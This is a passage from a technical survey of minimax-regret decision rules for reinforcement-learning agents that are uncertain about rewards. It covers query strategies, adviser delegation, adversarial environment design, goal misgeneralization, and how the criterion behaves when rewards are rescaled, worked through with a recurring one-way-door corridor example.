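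Suppose that, in the corridor, A and B keep their earlier bounds (0 to 2 per step for A, 0 to 10 for B) and U is worth between 0 and 1,000. Under "halve largest gap", the first seven questions are all about U, which the agent can never enter. "Current solution" never selects a question about U, because U's visitation frequency is zero under every policy. Its first question is whether B is worth at least 5. If so, B is certainly the better room, and the maximum regret falls from 5/3 to 0. If not, the maximum regret falls to 10/7 (about 1.43), and the next question is whether B is worth at least 2.5.

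In 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the "current solution" strategy reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. At the end, the reward ranges together were still 67.8% as wide as at the start. The "halve largest gap" strategy narrowed them to 15.6% of their starting width but reduced regret more slowly.

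The server-allocation problem had 900 state-action pairs. After 200 questions, regret was almost zero, and the agent had asked about only 12% of the pairs. When maximin policies guided the same rule for choosing questions, the agent asked about 68% of the pairs. The questions chosen using minimax regret were also so informative that, after the early stages, the minimax-regret policies had higher guaranteed values than the maximin policies.

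A large set of candidate rewards therefore may not require many questions, since most of the uncertainty may not affect the choice of policy. The procedure assumes that every answer is correct. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to later work, along with people's tendency to confuse the reward in a state with the value of the states it leads to. Someone who confuses the two when asked about B could send the agent through the wrong door, and it could not return.

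### Asking what the agent may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use minimax regret to choose which questions to ask. Their agent knows its task but not everything it may change along the way. Some features of the world are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the person permits a change.

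In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. It could cross a carpet, move boxes or open doors, but the person might mind any of these. The durations below are illustrative.

| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 5 |
| Past box 1 | box 1, door | 7 |
| Past box 2 | box 2, door | 8 |
| Around the boxes | door | 10 |
| Long detour | nothing | 14 |

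The agent first works out which features are worth asking about. It finds the best route with no unknown feature locked, which crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and finds the next best route, which moves box 1 and opens the door. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has found until no new ones appear. In the original example, the robot never asks about a third box or another door, because no answer would lead it to change them. A pruning rule lets it skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features, but in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each relevant feature.

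Suppose the agent may then ask one question about k features. For a set Q of k features, Zhang and colleagues define the maximum regret as

MR(Q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(π_Q)].

Here π′ is any route on the list that changes at most k unknown features, and π_Q is the best route whose changes to unknown features are limited to those that π′ changes and that are in Q. The adversary permits exactly the changes that π′ needs, and the agent can use only the permissions it asked for.

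With k = 2, suppose the agent asks about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the person would permit only box 1 and the door. The agent then takes 10 minutes, while asking about box 1 and the door would have allowed a 7-minute route, so the maximum regret is 3. Asking about box 1 and the door has a maximum regret of 9, because the person might permit only the carpet. Every pair other than the carpet and the door has a maximum regret of at least 7, so the agent asks about the carpet and the door.

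To avoid checking every possible question, the algorithm starts with one question and finds the route that gives that question the highest regret. It adds the features that route changes to its pool, then repeats this with new questions about features in the pool until the pool stops growing. It also skips any question that cannot be better than one it has already checked.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places. Their algorithm always found a question with the lowest maximum regret, and exhaustive search took much longer as k grew. A greedy method often did as well on small questions but did worse on larger ones, with the widest gap on questions about four carpets when all ten were relevant.

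A poor question can waste time but cannot make the agent unsafe, because the agent acts only on permissions it has received. This protects against irreversible changes as long as the list of features covers everything the person cares about. In the corridor, a robot that needs permission to go through either door would wait for it. If no answer came, the robot would lose 10 per step under r2.

### Delegating to an adviser

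People may find it easier to act than to answer questions about rewards. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an agent chooses at each step whether to act itself or let an adviser act, and it sees what the adviser does. The agent also observes rewards and has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and how the adviser behaves in it.

Kosoy calls the adviser sane if it never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value and, in every state, has a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is also nearly optimal in the short run.

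If r2 is the true reward function, a sane adviser in the corridor never enters A. It may wait, because one step of waiting does not reduce the long-run reward, but at each step it must enter B with probability above ε. A slow adviser can therefore still be useful.

The agent plans by Thompson sampling over its hypotheses. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates, and the adviser's choice helps it tell the hypotheses apart. While both r1 and r2 remain, the agent never chooses a door itself, since a sane adviser would avoid A under r2 and B under r1. It delegates until the adviser enters a room. For a fixed ε and a fixed rule for discarding unlikely hypotheses, the upper bound on the expected number of delegations grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

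With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that the regret under every hypothesis is at most of order

(1 − γ)^(1/4).

The bound therefore tends slowly to zero as the agent becomes more patient. To cut it by a factor of ten, 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks, has to grow by a factor of 10,000.

The same bound holds when some states corrupt both the adviser and the reward signal, as long as the adviser never enters them and the agent can avoid them without significant loss. Kosoy admits that this is unrealistic for humans, because it requires an adviser who can already avoid any catastrophe.

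#### Cohen's objection

In a comment on Kosoy's post, Michael Cohen pointed out that the proof for corrupt states assumes, "without loss of generality", that the agent can reach every state from the start, and discards any states the agent can't reach. Cohen objected that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to every state.

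The objection seems to confuse two kinds of reachability. Discarding the states that the agent cannot reach from the corridor removes U but keeps A and B, neither of which can be reached from the other. The remaining problem is still non-communicating and contains the irreversible choice. If the agent starts in A, only A remains and there is nothing left to decide. Plaut and colleagues likewise count a 2019 paper by Kosoy as one of only two earlier works that use outside help to bound regret in multichain MDPs. Kosoy's guarantee depends much more on the adviser, who has to know which doors are safe.

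### When asking for help is enough

Kosoy's agent chooses from a finite list of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that may never see the same input twice. Its payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of its payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes these payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

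Local generalisation, the assumption described earlier, here means that using an action the mentor recommends for one input on another input at distance d changes the payoff by at most Ld, for some constant L. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even under this assumption, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

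The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Advice about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 30,000 sections, it has no advice about at least 29,000 of them and guesses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 120,000, but the agent makes about 480,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

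The agent can succeed if it also knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the class to have finite Littlestone dimension or, when the inputs are not too concentrated, finite VC dimension. Both dimensions measure how freely a class of policies can fit arbitrary patterns. The method resembles the one described earlier. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to keep mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action it plans to take.

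If it takes n numbers to describe an input, total regret over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)). With n = 1, taking a thousand times as many steps cuts the bound on regret by a factor of about ten and raises the bound on questions by a factor of about 316, so the share of steps with a question falls.

This first paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a non-communicating MDP with a single attempt. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can. The proof splits the agent's regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Together they are at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, measured as a sum of payoffs. That regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), which gives the bound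 on total regret stated earlier. The bound on the number of questions grows at roughly the same rate as the bound on total regret.

Unlike Kosoy's guarantee, this one covers infinitely many states and needs no list of hypotheses. It still assumes that the agent knows the class of mentor policies, observes the state fully and measures distances between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

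There may also be no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain from acting when a single action may do irreparable harm. Its cautious algorithm has sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. However, the setting is a bandit problem, in which an action does not affect what the agent faces next, so the result does not cover the choice between two irreversible actions.

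## What minimax regret leaves undecided when some regret is unavoidable

Questions and mentors can reduce the regret an agent has to accept, but some often remains. In the corridor with one-way doors, an agent that never learns the true reward has a maximum regret of at least 10/11 under r1 and r2. Minimax regret still determines how often it should enter each room, but may leave open any other choice where less than 10/11 is at stake.

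### A harmless button

Suppose the corridor also has a button, which the agent can press on its way to either door. Pressing it does not affect the doors or the rooms' rewards under r1 and r2. Under a new candidate reward function, r5, the agent receives 0.9 per step forever once it has pressed the button, wherever it goes, and nothing otherwise.

An agent that presses the button with probability b has a regret of 0.9(1 − b) under r5. This is at most 0.9, slightly less than the regret of 0.909 that the choice between doors already makes unavoidable. Minimax regret therefore still requires the agent to enter A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, but lets it press the button with any probability. All these policies have a maximum regret of 10/11, although always pressing the button earns the maximum reward under r5 and does no harm under any candidate.

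A larger prize only partly solves the problem. If the button gave a reward of 1 per step, the agent would have to press it with probability at least 1/11, and if it gave 10, with probability at least 10/11. However large the prize, the agent can still walk past the button with some small probability, because a regret of up to 10/11 under r5 does not raise its maximum regret. With ordinary doors and observed rewards, the lowest maximum regret is zero, so the agent would have to press the button even if it gave only 0.001.

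*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a formula for the lowest expected regret in any choice between two actions, and the earlier formula for the corridor is a special case. Some regret is unavoidable whenever each action has some chance of being strictly better, even if both have the same expected value.

One possible repair is to add the Pareto condition that Carroll and colleagues used alongside their inaction test. The agent must then press the button, because pressing is better under r5 and no worse under r1 or r2. But suppose there is another candidate, r6, which gives a reward of −0.001 per step once the button has been pressed and 0 otherwise. Pressing is now slightly worse under r6, so the condition no longer rules out walking past. Minimax regret again allows either choice, although pressing gains 900 times as much under r5 as it loses under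 r6.

The tie also depends on how the designers describe their uncertainty. Here r5 is an alternative to r1 and r2, so the button and the doors never both matter under the same reward function. If the button might give a reward of 0.9 in addition to the rooms' rewards, the regrets add up and the maximum is 10/11 + 0.9(1 − b), so the agent must press the button to minimize it. A candidate set built from separate ranges for the values of A, B and the button includes such combinations, but a short list of competing hypotheses may not.

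### Adversaries that choose training levels

The same problem can occur when an adversary chooses what a neural network trains on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), designers can leave some features of an environment open, such as the positions of a maze's walls and goal, and an algorithm fills them in to produce training environments, or levels.

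Levels drawn at random rarely look like structured mazes, while an adversary that minimises the agent's reward can wall off the goal. Every policy then gets zero reward and the agent has nothing to learn, just as every policy tied under maximin when only room U gave reward.

Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for the agent's regret. The best policy for a new level is unknown, so they train a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for it. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

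1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The agent and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best result minus the agent's average result.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the agent learns to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward for an unsolvable maze. The antagonist and the agent both receive more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot. As the agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

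In two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a maximin adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never reached it. When the maximin adversary was allowed to push a simulated hopping robot at full strength, it made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

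Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a successful policy under three conditions. Every outcome must count as a success or a failure. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the difference between any two successes or any two failures. Finally, a single policy must succeed in every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret does not select it.

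The corridor does not meet the last condition. An agent can succeed under r1 or under r2, but no single policy is sure to succeed under both, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to training when that condition fails. Its main example is a T-maze, a passage that splits into two arms with a goal hidden in one. The agent receives 1 for finding the goal and −1 for failing. Choosing an arm by a fair coin flip earns 0 on average, which is a regret of 1, and no policy has a lower maximum regret over the two goal positions.

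The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9 and so regret never exceeds 0.9. At equilibrium it chooses each T-maze half the time and never chooses an ordinary maze. The agent has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes, and it gets no practice in the mazes it could learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The numbers are close to those for the button, but the consequences are worse. Pressing a button takes no skill, so an agent that chooses arbitrarily may still press it, but a network that rarely or never trains on ordinary mazes may not learn to solve them.

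Formally, the two T-mazes are different environments with the same reward rule, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But for an agent that cannot see the goal, this is equivalent to having two candidate reward functions, one for each arm.

One alternative is to choose levels by "learnability", which *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes as p(1 − p) for an agent that solves a level with probability p. Levels that the agent always or never solves score zero. But if the agent guesses in a T-maze, it solves the maze half the time, so the maze scores 0.25, the maximum. Both T-mazes score zero only if the agent always picks the same arm.

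#### Refining the criterion in stages

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret but add further stages. Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works as follows:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise when it follows this policy in those levels. A situation here means everything the agent has observed and done so far.
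3. Let the adversary choose only from the remaining levels, and minimise the maximum regret over them by changing the agent's behaviour in other situations.
4. Repeat until an adversary has used every level.

The agent keeps its original guarantee because it behaves as before in the levels with the highest regret. Its maximum regret over the remaining levels cannot rise, since it can always keep its previous policy, but that regret may stay higher than necessary if a remaining level looks the same as one from an earlier stage.

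The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with neural networks. It collects high-regret levels and trains on them for a fixed time. It then starts a new collection that excludes levels the agent cannot tell apart from earlier ones, and it updates the policy only where the agent can recognise a difference. Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with a standard method that keeps a single collection of high-regret levels. They gave both methods exact regrets, so errors in estimating regret could not explain the results.

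When T-mazes were available, the standard method trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi went on to train on other levels and solved more of the test mazes. The result was similar when the adversary could blindfold the agent. The standard method then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, although its agents still solved many test mazes.

In another test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some levels it could see which lever was correct. In the others, the correct lever was hidden and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Agents trained with either method found the hidden lever about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate by guessing. Both agents satisfied minimax regret, but when the correct lever was visible, the ReMiDi agent always chose it, while the standard method's agent still chose more or less at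 random.

The last test used simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk forward while the adversary disturbed its movements. In others it had to guess a hidden action, for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average score over ten runs for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Single collection of high-regret levels | Maximin adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
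| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret. They note such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well in every level and the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. They expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve and the environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires information about which observations each set of levels can produce, which may be impractical to obtain outside small simulations.

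#### The button again

The refinement helps only if the agent can tell the remaining cases from the worst ones. If a light in the corridor came on whenever r5 was true, the agent could fix its behaviour for the dark corridor in the first stage, then learn in the second stage to press the button when the light is on.

Without the light, the corridor looks the same under r1, r2 and r5. The first stage therefore fixes everything the agent does there, including whether it presses the button. If the first policy happens to walk past the button, every later stage must do the same. So the refinement does not settle the original example, where only an unseen reward varies.

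A stronger rule, leximinimax regret, would settle the choice by comparing policies with the same maximum regret on their second-highest regret, then their third, and so on. For r1, r2 and r5, the two highest regrets are both 10/11, and the third is 0.9(1 − b), which is lowest if the agent always presses. If r6's penalty were 0.5 per step instead of 0.001, the agent would make 0.9(1 − b) equal to 0.5b by pressing with probability 0.64. Beukman and colleagues mention this rule as a direction for future work. The rule is easy to apply to a short list of candidates, but a polytope contains candidates whose regrets are arbitrarily close to the highest, so there may be no second-highest regret to compare.

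### Learning the intended goal from rare cases

The strongest evidence for minimax regret comes from problems in which the agent can see what it needs to know. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn the wrong goal because it worked just as well as the right one during training. For example, a mouse that always finds cheese in the top left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, and then fail when the cheese is elsewhere.

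The true reward, for reaching the cheese, stays the same throughout. Only the levels vary. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the wrong goal (the corner) falls more than C short of the best attainable value for the true one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when people use the agent. Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can happen if it stops within ε of the best possible result. They prove two theorems:

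- If training maximises average reward, all values lie between 0 and 1, and α is no larger than ε, the result may be a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and later loses more than βC.
- If training minimises maximum regret, the resulting policy is within ε of the best attainable value for any mixture of levels.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner can meet this condition, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, or 0.01 on average. If all levels after training are distinguishing with C = 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 on average. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels would have found those levels and added them to training.

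The second theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε everywhere. When the agent cannot see everything, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that it comes within ε + g of the best value, where

g = lowest achievable maximum regret − unavoidable regret in the levels where people use the agent.

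The criterion guarantees little about the button. If r5 is true, all regret is avoidable, so g is 10/11 − 0, or about 0.909. But the best policy earns only 0.9, so even an agent that earns nothing meets the guarantee. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues.

#### Results in three grid worlds

Experiments tested the theory on three tasks in 13 × 13 mazes. In the first, the cheese was in the corner in ordinary levels and could be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In the second, the cheese was on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing ones. In the third, the mouse earned a reward for opening chests with keys. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

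The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random levels with two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL. PLR stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels to create similar ones.

With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough. Both regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task with 1%. ACCEL with exact regrets learned the right goal in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Longer ordinary training helped only a little. In the dish task, when few levels were distinguishing, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based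 methods.

The exact regrets came from a program that solved each maze. In practice, designers have to estimate the best attainable value, for instance from the highest reward the agent has received in that level. With such estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key task. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates of their regret were too low. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) treats this as a fundamental difficulty, since poor estimates can also favour levels in which the agent does badly because of randomness. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates miss challenging levels. Their own estimate gave better results, especially in larger environments.

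Maximin failed here too. For most training mixtures in the corner task, around 80% of the levels that a maximin adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained with maximin did poorly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

In the dish task, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can never get the cheese. This irreversible choice creates no unavoidable regret, because the mouse can see both objects and can learn from training which one is rewarded. Minimax regret can therefore handle an irreversible choice if the agent can identify the right option before choosing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward is correct even in rare levels, whereas the agent in the corridor does not know the true reward.

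### One policy for many rewards that fit a demonstration

PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) applies the same kind of training to uncertainty about rewards. The adversary chooses a reward function instead of a level, and the environment stays the same. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) starts from demonstrations and keeps every reward function under which the best policy beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin. PAGAR then trains a policy to minimize its maximum regret over this set, again using an antagonist to estimate the best attainable value. Huang and colleagues built their set in a similar way but used maximin.

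If the agent can copy the expert, its regret from doing so is at most the margin under every candidate in the set, so the minimax regret policy's maximum regret is also at most the margin. Suppose an expert in the corridor enters B without pressing the button. The expert's regret is 1 under r1, 0 under r2 and 0.9 under r5. With a margin of 0.5, only r2 remains of these three, and the agent enters B with no regret. With a margin of 1, all three remain, the lowest maximum regret is again 10/11, and minimax regret doesn't determine whether the agent presses the button.

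A wide margin brings back the original problem, but a narrow one may exclude the true reward. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a narrow set and adjusting it based on the results. Their guarantee that the agent will accomplish the task also requires that some policy have low regret across the whole set, and they expect the expert's policy to meet this condition. Dennis and colleagues place a similar condition on levels.

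Zhou and Li tested PAGAR on small mazes in which the agent saw only the area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR needed less practice than two standard imitation methods to reach high rewards. It also did better when the demonstrations came from one type of maze and the agent had to learn in others. When it could learn only from recorded data, PAGAR raised the average scores of an existing method on three of four simulated robots (from 81 to 93 on the half-cheetah, for example) and matched it on the fourth.

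In all these tests, the expert demonstrated a single task, so a policy with low regret was available. The results support using minimax regret to handle ambiguous demonstrations, but none of the tests involved a choice between irreversible options that are each best under a different reward function.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) gives a small worked example in which only the agent's first action matters and chance determines the rest. The task is to visit each of two states with a probability of at least one half within five steps. To succeed, the agent must choose the second of its two actions with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.70. An agent that optimizes the single reward function that best explains the demonstrations always chooses the second action, so it fails. When the set of candidate reward functions is wide enough, minimax regret gives a policy that mixes the two actions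 within the required range.

Randomising works here because the task is stated in probabilities, whereas an agent in the corridor that randomises still ends up in one room permanently.

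## Rescaled rewards, new options and changes of plan

In the corridor, a minimax regret agent enters A with probability 1/11 because r2's prize is ten times as large as r1's. If both prizes were 1, the probability would be 1/2. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the units chosen for each reward function. It can also depend on rooms the agent could enter but never does, and on whether it recalculates its regret after a door has closed behind it.

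### Changing a reward's scale or zero point

Multiplying every reward in a candidate by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which policies are best under that candidate. If designers apply the same change to all the candidates, maximin and minimax regret also still select the same policies. Problems arise when the candidates come from different people or methods and nobody has put them on a common scale.

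If r2 gives a reward of x per step in B instead of 10, a maximin agent enters A with probability x/(1 + x), and a minimax regret agent enters A with probability 1/(1 + x). When x is 1,000, the maximin agent almost always enters A and the minimax regret agent almost always enters B.

Adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change the maximin choice but not the minimax regret choice. If we add 10 to every reward under r1, including the corridor's, every policy earns at least 10 under r1 and at most 10 under r2. The worst case is then always r2, so maximin switches from door A to door B. Each policy's regret stays the same because the constant raises its value and the best policy's value equally.

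Relative regret removes the effect of scale by dividing regret by the best attainable value. In the corridor it is 1 − p under r1 and 10p/10 = p under r2, so the agent enters each room with probability 1/2, however large either prize is. Under r3 the best attainable value is 0, so relative regret is 0/0 and has no defined value. Constants matter again too:

| Constant added to r1 | Best attainable value under r1 | Probability of entering A |
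|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1/12 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 10/11 |

If the constant is −2, the best attainable value is −1. Entering the wrong room then has a relative regret of −1, which counts as better than the 0 for entering the right one.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* uses proportional regret because it avoids both problems, and sets it to 0 for candidates like r3. But proportional regret gives full weight to candidates under which the agent's choice makes almost no difference. Suppose the only candidates are r2 and a reward function that gives a reward of 0.001 in A and a huge reward in U. Under ordinary minimax regret, the agent enters A with a probability of about 0.0001. Under proportional regret, it enters A or B with equal probability, because the 0.001 is the whole gap between the best and worst attainable values. If the 0.001 falls to exactly 0,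 the agent abruptly switches to always entering B.

The next table shows whether the selected policies can change when each candidate gets its own multiplier or its own constant.

| Criterion | Own positive multiplier | Own constant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | can change | can change |
| Minimax regret | can change | same |
| Highest expected value under a prior | can change | same |
| Lowest maximum relative regret | same | can change |
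| Lowest maximum proportional regret | same | same |
| Never worse than a baseline | same | same |

Surviving both changes is an advantage only if the scales are arbitrary.

Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that minimax regret needs a common scale across candidate rewards, even though regret compares policies only within one candidate. They extend a set of axioms by John Milnor, and their "states" correspond to candidate rewards here. Only one of the axioms, symmetry, compares payoffs across states. It requires that relabelling the states leave preferences unchanged, but it applies only to payoffs that are possible in both. If every payoff possible in one state is lower than every payoff possible in another, a rule that ignores one of the two states can satisfy all the axioms. The axioms single out minimax regret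 only if the ranges overlap. The ranges of r1 (0 to 1) and r2 (0 to 10) overlap, but adding 10 to r1 shifts its range to 10 to 11 and removes the overlap. Minimax regret still gives the same answer, but the axioms no longer require its use.

Puppe and Schlag also cover maximin joy, which subtracts the worst attainable value from each policy's value instead of comparing it with the best. Constants cancel here too. But under r3 every policy has a joy of 0, so maximin joy produces the same tie as maximin.

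### Choosing a reference point

The problem with constants came up in the experiments in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a route's reward is again a weighted sum of its features. The robot draws a sample of possible weights and takes the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

Suppose the robot must choose between two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. If we subtract φ₂ from both, the second action scores 0 under every weight vector w and the first scores w·(φ₁ − φ₂). The first action's worst score is then negative unless it is at least as good as the second under every sampled weight vector, so the robot nearly always takes the second. Subtracting φ₁ instead would favour the first action in the same way. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose the same action whichever we subtracted.

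The paper concludes that rewards need a reference point, and compares three:

- *The starting state.* Its features become 0, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- *Training behaviour.* The average features from training become 0, so the robot tends to behave as it would have in training.
- *All other routes.* The robot subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all routes, which is a smoothed version of the best attainable reward.

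In the paper's tests, robots trained on dirt and grass faced maps that also contained lava. Using the training behaviour as the reference point worked best. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the best reference point to vary between applications.

These reference points lead to very different policies in the corridor. With the starting state as the reference point, maximin still enters A with probability 10/11, even if somebody has added 10 to r1. If the reference point is the agent's behaviour in training, and it always entered B there, its gain is p under r1 and −10p under r2, so maximin always enters B. With the logarithm, if entering A, entering B and waiting forever each count as one route, maximin enters A with probability 0.14, close to the 0.09 of minimax regret. Subtracting a reference point removes any constant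 added to a candidate reward function, but not a factor that multiplies it.

If a reward function explains an expert's demonstrations, so does the same function multiplied by a thousand, so candidates inferred from demonstrations can have any scale. Lazzati and Metelli point out that worst-case regret over all such functions is infinite for any policy the agent could use in a new environment. Worst-case methods therefore limit every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, but it is unclear what bias the choice of range introduces.

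Designers who cannot settle on one criterion can check how a policy performs on the others. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) does this for pricing, comparing revenue, regret and the ratio of revenue to the best possible. It divides each result by the best result possible on that criterion (or the reverse for regret, where lower is better), so every score lies between 0 and 1. Applied to the corridor with r1 and r2, this gives:

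| Policy | Probability of A | Score for guaranteed value | Score for maximum regret | Score for lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.91 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Minimax regret | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Minimax relative regret | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Best compromise | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Even the best compromise gets less than a third of the best possible result on two of the three criteria.

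### Adding a room that changes the choice

For the next dispute, suppose the agent cannot randomise and must choose between rooms with these rewards per step under two new candidates, r7 and r8:

| Room | r7 | r8 | Maximum regret without Z | Maximum regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 7 | – | 7 |

While Z's door is locked, Z doesn't affect the choice, just like room U, and the agent enters X. Unlocking the door raises the best attainable value under r8 from 4 to 7. This raises X's regret under r8 to 7, so the agent switches from X to Y, even though it doesn't use the unlocked door.

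This looks irrational. The University of Washington's *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance* describes a diner who chooses chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake on hearing that the ice cream has run out. The diner violates Chernoff's condition, under which an option that is right to choose from a set is also right to choose from any subset that contains it. Minimax regret also violates the condition, because it picks Y when all three rooms are available but not when only X and Y are. Someone who wanted the agent in Y could exploit this by unlocking Z.

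Allowing the agent to randomise changes the example but doesn't remove the problem. While Z is locked, the agent enters X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Once Z is open, it enters X or Z with equal probability. It no longer uses Y, because entering X with probability 3/7 and Z with probability 4/7 is worth 4 under both candidates, at least as much as Y pays. But if Y paid 6 and 4, and Z paid 0 and 4.5, opening Z would reduce the probability of X from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the agent would never enter Z.

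Maximin selects Y with or without Z, because a room's guaranteed value doesn't depend on the other rooms. Puppe and Schlag express the difference through an axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a new option never change the ranking of the old ones. Maximin satisfies this axiom, but minimax regret satisfies it only for new options that are never uniquely best. If Z's reward under r8 were 4 instead of 7, Z would only match Y there, and opening it wouldn't change how minimax regret ranks the other rooms.

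When payoff ranges overlap, maximin is the only criterion that satisfies both full independence and the other axioms that Puppe and Schlag use, but it treats all policies alike in the corridor once r3 is a candidate. Giving every candidate equal probability also satisfies full independence, but violates the axiom that listing the same candidate twice must make no difference.

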